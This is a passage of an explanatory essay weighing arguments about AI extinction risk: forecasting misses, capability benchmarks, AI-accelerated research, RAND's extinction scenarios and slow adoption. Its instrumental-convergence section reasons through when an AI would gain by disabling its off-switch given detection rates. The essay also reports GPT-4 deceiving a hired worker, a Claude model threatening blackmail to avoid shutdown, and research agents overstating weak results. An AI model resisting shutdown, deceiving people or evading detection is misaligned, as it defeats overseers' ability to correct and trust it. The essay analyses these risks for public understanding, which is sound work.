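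This criticism of the numbers is hard to answer. Nobody can tell a 3% risk from a 6% risk, and a minister who chose one policy at 3% and a different one at 6% would be fooling himself. Many defenders of forecasting would concede this but dispute what follows from it.

According to AI Impacts, people used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. A survey can refute that claim even if every estimate in it is a guess. The group also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology is already a bet on how dangerous it is, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It still calls its respondents' forecasts rough estimates and would rather see them prompt further analysis than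 have anyone act on the exact figures.

A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that precision hardly matters, because a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for those two numbers. But it would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because the sceptics of 2023 put the chance at 0.12%, and the "1 in X" experiment produced figures far below that. At some point the chance becomes too small to justify burdensome restrictions, though it might still justify minor precautions.

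Aryeh Englander made the most awkward reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of their newsletter. He accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would increase the risk. He does not conclude that restrictions are right, and he would welcome policies that help across a range of possible risks.

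The same reply applies to "not in my lifetime", which is also a forecast. It has no better reference class than p(doom) has, and there is no theory for estimating how many discoveries still separate today's systems from dangerous ones. Hardly anyone who makes such a remark has a record of scored predictions about AI, although Rodney Brooks has published dated, checkable ones. Humanity's survival so far gives little reason to assume it will survive after machines that outthink people arrive, because every past year went by without such machines. Anyone who rejects Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% as a guess should therefore give no more credence to an equally confident estimate of zero.

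### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction yet, but the same people have made predictions about AI's progress, and some of those can now be checked. AI has mostly progressed faster than they predicted.

The clearest miss concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. The experts came closer, with a probability nearly four times as high, but they too had thought it very unlikely.

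Research mathematics may also have surprised the institute's later panel. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. If the chance was the same each year, 60% by 2040 means about 6% in the first year. OpenAI claimed its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. If mathematicians accept it, AI will have solved or helped to solve one of the problems much sooner than the median expert thought likely.

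The panel also underestimated how quickly software would progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest task, measured by the time human experts need, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had therefore happened in under three weeks. The record can jump whenever METR tests a new model, so a sudden rise doesn't necessarily mean that the final figure will be far above the forecast.

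Three misses are only part of the record, and surprising results get more attention than correct forecasts. The misses are also related, since a general improvement in AI reasoning would contribute to all three. But all three forecasts erred in the same direction, and the forecasters have noticed. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which halved the gap between the groups.

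These misses are a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panels' median dates. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who misjudged how fast AI learns mathematics can still be right that people will keep it under control.

AI Impacts' respondents have moved in the same direction. In 2016 they expected machines to outdo people at every task in 45 years. By 2024 their estimate had fallen to 18 years, though only eight had passed. Some of the change may come from the larger pool of researchers that AI Impacts began to invite in 2023. But respondents have moved the date earlier in every survey since the first, and if a group's forecasts are as good as its information allows, nobody should be able to guess which way it will revise them next.

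## The argument that dangerous AI is decades away

Scientists who think AI will not become dangerous for decades usually start from what it cannot do. Their argument has three premises:

1. To threaten humanity, an AI system would need certain abilities that current systems lack.
2. Present methods will not produce those abilities, however much computing power companies add.
3. Finding methods that do produce them will take decades.

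The conclusion depends on all three premises. Someone who accepts only the first two could still expect a researcher to find the missing method next year. The third premise has the least evidence, and some of the best-known defenders of the other two do not hold it.

### The missing abilities

Yann LeCun's main complaint about large language models is that they have no model of the physical world, which people use to foresee what will happen when a glass slides off a table. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as the largest language models have from text. An AI system without a model of the physical world would struggle to run a laboratory or a factory, and the people it needed for most physical work could refuse to do it.

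In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was a decade away, partly because models don't keep learning after they are trained. A model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless other software saves notes and shows them to it again. Karpathy also said that coding agents had been little help when he wrote nanochat, a small chatbot program, because its code was unlike the code they had been trained on. A system that could not learn from experience would be at a disadvantage in a long contest with people who kept changing their defences.

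Long plans are difficult because mistakes accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its errors, it will complete a 100-step plan only 37% of the time. Taking power from humanity would surely need more steps than that, and people would be trying to interfere.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, generalise badly to problems unlike those in their training data. In a June 2025 post, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he cited an Apple study in which models that reason before they answer failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, once there were enough discs. Critics replied that the larger puzzles needed more moves than the models could write out in one answer. Generalisation may be the most important ability on the list, since there are no examples of a successful takeover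 to train a system on.

Two of these three critics have given timelines, and neither expects a wait of decades. Karpathy estimates about ten years, and LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. Rodney Brooks's forecast extends to 2050, but it is about robots.

### What AI researchers think of present methods

The best evidence that the second premise is widely held comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found shortcomings in current systems much like those the critics had described. The systems struggled with long-term planning, could not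 learn continuously, had no structured memory of past events, and understood too little about causes and physical reality.

The panel also surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

That is a large majority, but the question specified no date and did not cover how long it would take to find a better approach. A respondent who expected AGI by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely" because she thought AGI required one more good idea.

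It is also hard to say what counts as a current approach. Models that reason at length before answering were only months old when the panel was at work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines by how well each predicted results outside the data used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Researchers would disagree about whether these models are a new method or an extension of old ones. Either an important new method arrived in well under a decade, or the old methods could achieve more than many people thought.

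### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly direct test of whether a system can cope with new problems and learn from experience. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The games involve no language and almost no background knowledge. A system scores lower if it needs more actions than people do.

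*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game in the test, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on this series of tests, attributed a similar earlier gap to a lack of "autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 had closed by September.

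| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model tested | Standard | Below 1% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to make them fit, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is unfair to Sol because the models were tested under different conditions. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admitted that it had made this mistake too, and pointed out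 that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard set-up at maximum effort.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to danger, because anyone who put such a model to work would give it the best memory available. The higher score also counts against the second premise. Part of the apparent inability to learn was an inability to remember, and engineers fixed much of that without a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score in July by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, claims an even larger but unverified gain for Claude Opus 5, from its official 30.16% to 99.95%.

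Astra also learned quickly. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize's human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra achieved this efficiency by writing down each game's rules in its own compact notation and planning with them, so it evidently can build a working model of an unfamiliar world if that world is simple enough.

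ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, they always respond to the same action in the same way, and they have a definite end. LeCun could fairly object that a kitchen has none of these properties. The scores also don't show that Astra would remember next month what it learned today. But a score can go from under 1% to above 60% in six months, so it is risky to base a forecast of decades on an ability that AI lacks now.

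### Mathematics and longer tasks

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and its hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 98%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but corrections can't explain a rise of that size. The test's main limitation is that a person has already chosen each problem and made sure it has an answer.

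METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete come closer to measuring long plans. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take many hours, so the same scale can cover both weak and powerful models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and its best model two years later had one of 12 hours. METR's next result, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, was "at least 16 hours". METR warns that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

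The horizon doubled every seven months on the original trend, but among recent models it has doubled about every three and a half months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Going from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a year's work for one person, takes about seven doublings. Models would reach 2,000 hours in the spring of 2030 at the slower rate and in the spring of 2028 at the faster one. If they took until 2056, each doubling would have to last more than four years. Trends do break, but anyone who expects a thirty-year wait is predicting a very sharp break in this one.

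A model with a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would still not be AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written when the best models could handle tasks of about an hour, argued that METR's original study said little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Good test scores have misled people before. By 2018 language models could beat people at a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most work. METR's tasks are clean, with clear instructions and results that are easy to check, while most jobs are messier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to measure the difference, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The models still struggle with such complex work, and 80,000 Hours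 counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

Reliability is another limit. Most employers have little use for a model that fails half the time, and at 80% success the same Mythos preview could handle only tasks of up to about three hours. If a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run companies unsupervised. It is less reassuring about the risk of attacks, because a hacker who fails half the time can usually try again.

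### The rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful recent evidence of what AI agents cannot do. They asked an agent to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, the AI conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. It could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would any conference submission.

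The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

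Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had also argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. None of this seems enough to explain such low scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes in a second run on one of the questions. However, neither model is the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better ones.

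Their result also bears on a popular argument for fast progress. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that AI researchers spend much of their day on jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that models can now do jobs of that length. He is probably right about those jobs, but the agents failed at deciding which jobs were worth doing and when to start over, and a person has to make those decisions several times in any long project.

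### If AI does the research

Even if the sceptics are right that AGI needs methods nobody has yet found, AI may help people find them. If AI speeds up AI research, discoveries that would have taken decades could come much sooner. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a bold version of this claim, in which hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

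The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is close. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can still automate only short chunks of research. He also argues that each improvement is harder to find than the last and needs more computing power and money. In September 2026, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. OpenAI's figures also leave room for doubt about how independent its agents are. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed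 successfully.

Anthropic, too, had found no sustained doubling of its own research pace, though there was already some reason to treat its assessments cautiously. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, because it had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

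METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was measured with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

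These findings make Naam's remark that there was no visible acceleration out of date. Outsiders could hardly have seen it, because some of the evidence comes from models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

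The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. METR puts the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times when all sources of uncertainty are included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

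The figure from Anthropic that deserves the least weight comes from informal polls, in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, with good reason. In its own 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower, as Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* recounts. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

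### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A pace that has doubled may double again or level off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power. They show that it might not, even once machines can design better machines, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. I. J. Good had thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow at that point.

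The feedback has three links. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. An elasticity measures the strength of each link, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The feedback sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than one:

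(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They put the first at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been roughly tripling every year. They put the third at about 6.5 in their units, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the process going, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

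Nobody has measured the middle link properly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the spring of 2026. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort by a factor of about 1.9 instead of the necessary three, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

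This is much closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate, since going from 9% to 15% requires the link to be about 1.7 times stronger, rather than 5–10 times. The 9% is probably too high, because it rests on what staff said about themselves and because faster staff do not speed up the experiments, which need computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues think the link is strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. By the same arithmetic, staff would have had to report a gain of roughly ten times over those 16 points to reach the threshold. In October they reported a gain of 12 times. They were using even better models by then, so the gain needed was larger, and the poll deserves little trust, but sceptics should not find the result reassuring.

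Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be uneven. AI might become very good at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and that could be enough to keep improving the algorithms. It would not necessarily make AI better at laboratory science or managing people. In fields where answers are harder to check, models will probably need to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests this will take a new paradigm. Politics may also slow progress. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

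A scientist who thinks AGI is thirty years away may mean thirty years of progress at the 2024 pace. If the pace stays at 1.9 times that, the wait falls to about 16 years. If it starts at 1.9 times and doubles every two years, the wait is between five and six years. If the missing discovery is one that AI cannot help with, the wait is still thirty years. He may be right about how much work remains, but he also needs a reason to think that AI won't help do it.

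METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading its findings. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz is very worried too, but thinks some people are overreacting. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but does not expect it.

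### Whether a catastrophe needs AGI

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because different dangers require different abilities. An AI system trying to replace humanity would eventually need to understand the physical world, if only to keep its power stations running. But a system that broke into computers would hardly need that understanding. It would need skill with software, which is where AI is improving fastest and would advance furthest if progress accelerated unevenly.

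Joseph Carlsmith's argument does not require AGI either, only good planning and exceptional ability at some of the skills that bring power. Astra's results suggest that planning in an unfamiliar setting is now possible, at least on a small scale. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test could not manage six days and $3,000 sensibly, which suggests that the other skills may take longer.

Noah Smith, the economist who publishes Noahpinion, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and doubts that people should be arguing about it. He wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" either way. If he is right, even slow and steady progress would bring systems far beyond today's within the lifetime of most living adults, and perhaps within Sir Paul Nurse's.

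Misuse needs the missing abilities least of all, because a terrorist who asks a model for help already has them himself.

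## The argument that even very capable AI would not wipe out humanity

Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still doubt that it will kill everyone. They may think that it would have no motive to, that eight billion people spread across the planet are too hard to kill, or that people adopt new technology slowly enough to catch dangerous systems in time. The first two reasons apply almost regardless of when AGI arrives, so someone who accepts them need not limit their doubt to their own lifetime. Slow adoption protects people only for a while, so it better supports the view that the risk is distant.

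### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Humans often want to dominate one another because they evolved in groups where high status brought food and mates, and language models have no such history. LeCun has pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another.

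Many of the people these scientists are answering would agree that intelligence alone will not make a machine seek power. Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, intelligence alone will not make a machine kind either. The two sides disagree about what a system would do in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

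Brookings accepted in its 2025 commentary that AI models are tools without purposes of their own, yet denied that this makes them safe. Someone who gives a capable system a goal usually leaves it to find the steps. Yoshua Bengio, whom the commentary quotes, describes this as the system "forming its own subgoals", and he thinks the subgoal of survival creates the most dangerous scenario. The reasoning behind the instrumental convergence thesis, extended to power over people, goes like this:

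1. The system compares possible plans and picks the one most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Almost any plan fails if someone switches the system off, or gives it a different goal, halfway through.
3. Other things being equal, a plan that prevents this is therefore more likely to succeed.
4. Money, computing power and access to other machines also make most plans more likely to succeed.
5. People hold the switch and most of the resources, so a plan that weakens their ability to interfere is more likely to succeed still.

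None of these steps requires fear, pride or hatred. A system that keeps a warehouse stocked might resist being unplugged even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't order anything while it is off.

Models already find subgoals that nobody gave them. When researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a website's check for robots, it pretended to have poor eyesight so that the worker would agree. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic used as a test, a Claude model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its work. These examples fit the reasoning above, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The models learned from human writing, which is full of lies and blackmail, so they may have been imitating people under pressure.

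The reasoning can fail in several places. Real systems may have a loose collection of habits instead of one goal that governs everything they do, in which case step 1 does not describe them. Steps 2 to 4 matter little for short tasks, since more money would not help a system translate a page in ten seconds. A system might also give weight to things besides its goal, which is David Thorstad's objection.

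Even a system whose only goal is to finish its task may do better by not resisting shutdown. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing if nobody interferes, and there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 72% of the time. If it could disable the switch without anyone noticing, it would succeed 90% of the time. But if people notice half of all such attempts and immediately shut the system down, tampering lowers its chance of success to 45%. Tampering improves its chance of success only if people would notice fewer than one attempt in five.

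Close supervision can make even a ruthless system behave well. But such a system would look the same as a trustworthy one until it became good at avoiding detection, so good behaviour now is weak evidence of how more capable systems will behave.

Resisting shutdown also falls far short of ending human control. The warehouse system would benefit from a backup power supply but very little from an army. The conclusion that it would disempower humanity also requires assuming that its goal has no natural limit, that it could win, and that fighting would serve it better than bargaining. LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence alone does not guarantee any of these conditions, but they have not shown that developers will never accidentally build a system that meets them all.

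### How hard it is to kill everyone

The broadcaster Timandra Harkness, writing on UnHerd (2026), thinks it unlikely that even a superintelligent AI could end all human life, because people have already survived ice ages, plagues, volcanoes and nuclear bombs. However, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. An intelligent opponent, unlike a natural disaster, would also adapt when people found shelter.

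RAND tried to work out what a very capable AI would have to do to wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate, not whether it would try.

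Nuclear war ranked as the least likely way for AI to wipe out humanity. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even firestorms in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that some people would survive the nuclear winter and might rebuild.

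Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. His team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, but the pathogens would also have to infect everyone. If one person in a thousand escaped infection by living somewhere remote or shutting out strangers, about eight million people would survive however deadly the disease was. The AI would then have to find and kill them in some other way. RAND could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

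The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live, whereas people could survive warming from carbon dioxide by retreating towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's description of this as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But RAND found it unclear what AI would contribute, since the chemistry is already known and the hard part would be hiding an industry of that size from international inspectors.

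RAND concluded that in all three scenarios, an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would have to run without them because it would still have survivors to deal with after society had collapsed. At present, an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. Vermeer thinks it plausible, though, that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

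Some of these obstacles may weaken. Other researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a body. The methods could also be combined. As The Sociable reports, a disease would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. A much smaller population would also be more likely to die out in the next natural disaster. Vermeer's claim that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction is fair, but he did not find it impossible.

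The study is also limited to methods its authors had thought of. Stuart Russell told AFP that a future AI might act in ways beyond human understanding, such as removing oxygen from the atmosphere. He may be right, but no evidence could refute an argument that relies on methods nobody can imagine.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes the more concrete objection that an AI might take control without first killing everyone. People rarely seize power by killing all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its nine million people, or about 0.01%. An AI might need no more violence than that, or it might get its way through propaganda and hired help. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

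The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because an invading army had already crossed much of the country, and foreign armies drove it out five years later. By Bostrom's standard, the occupation was endurable. But if an AI took control of the whole world, there would be no outside army to drive it out.

One commenter complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. This is a reasonable defence of RAND, but it doesn't justify citing the study to show that AI poses no existential threat, because that term also covers permanent loss of control.

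Loss of control also looks easier than extinction by RAND's own list of requirements. An AI could take control without aiming to kill anyone, and it could still rely on people to run the power stations. RAND thinks extinction could not happen by accident, partly because the actor causing it would have to hide its actions from people who would otherwise stop it. But an AI would not need to hide once people had lost the power to stop it. It might then ruin the climate or take over farmland while pursuing some other goal, much as people have wiped out other species without meaning to.

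Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes an expert who thinks that people could lose control to machines, either quickly to a rogue AI or gradually, and that extinction could then be more likely than not. RAND's calculations do not cover gradual loss of control, because nobody launches an attack.

Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down to avoid what he calls "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and watch more closely for new diseases, all of which would help whether or not AI caused the catastrophe. He also supports research on AI safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in the same month as RAND's report, argues that the present course is unacceptably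 likely to end in extinction and that the United States should build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. The RAND study cannot settle this disagreement, because the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether an AI would attempt it, and Vermeer's team did not address that question.

### Slow adoption

An AI with both the motive and the means to wipe out humanity would still need access to the world's important machinery, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to grant it slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" even though both transformed society. They use the word to mean that people will stay in charge of AI and absorb it much as they absorbed earlier inventions.

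*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society. Narayanan's slides divide diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology. Adaptation usually takes longest. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories.

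A model that does well in tests has therefore completed only the first process. A hospital that wants it to prescribe drugs must still check it on real patients, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

People are slowest to hand over control to AI in the places where it could do the most damage, which limits the harm. A system would have to prove itself in smaller jobs before anyone let it run a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took instructions literally enough to turn the world into paper clips would fail at those jobs. Their argument holds up for clumsy systems but is weaker for one that behaves well only because people would otherwise catch it, since that system would pass every early test.

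To deal with the dangers that remain, they propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whose exact form nobody can predict. Better software security, for example, would help against criminals, rogue agents and ordinary bugs. They prefer resilience to keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already does, such as deepfakes.

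Others support the same policy without sharing the whole outlook. Harkness wants governments to protect infrastructure that can fail even without AI, and cites a fire at one electricity substation that closed Heathrow Airport. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for putting resilience at the centre of American AI strategy. Resilience is worth having on almost any view of AI, though it helps most with disasters that leave some people able to recover.

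Critics have mostly disputed the claim that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. She calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is normal because its effects arrive gradually "at first", and an accelerating change can indeed look like a slow one in its first years.

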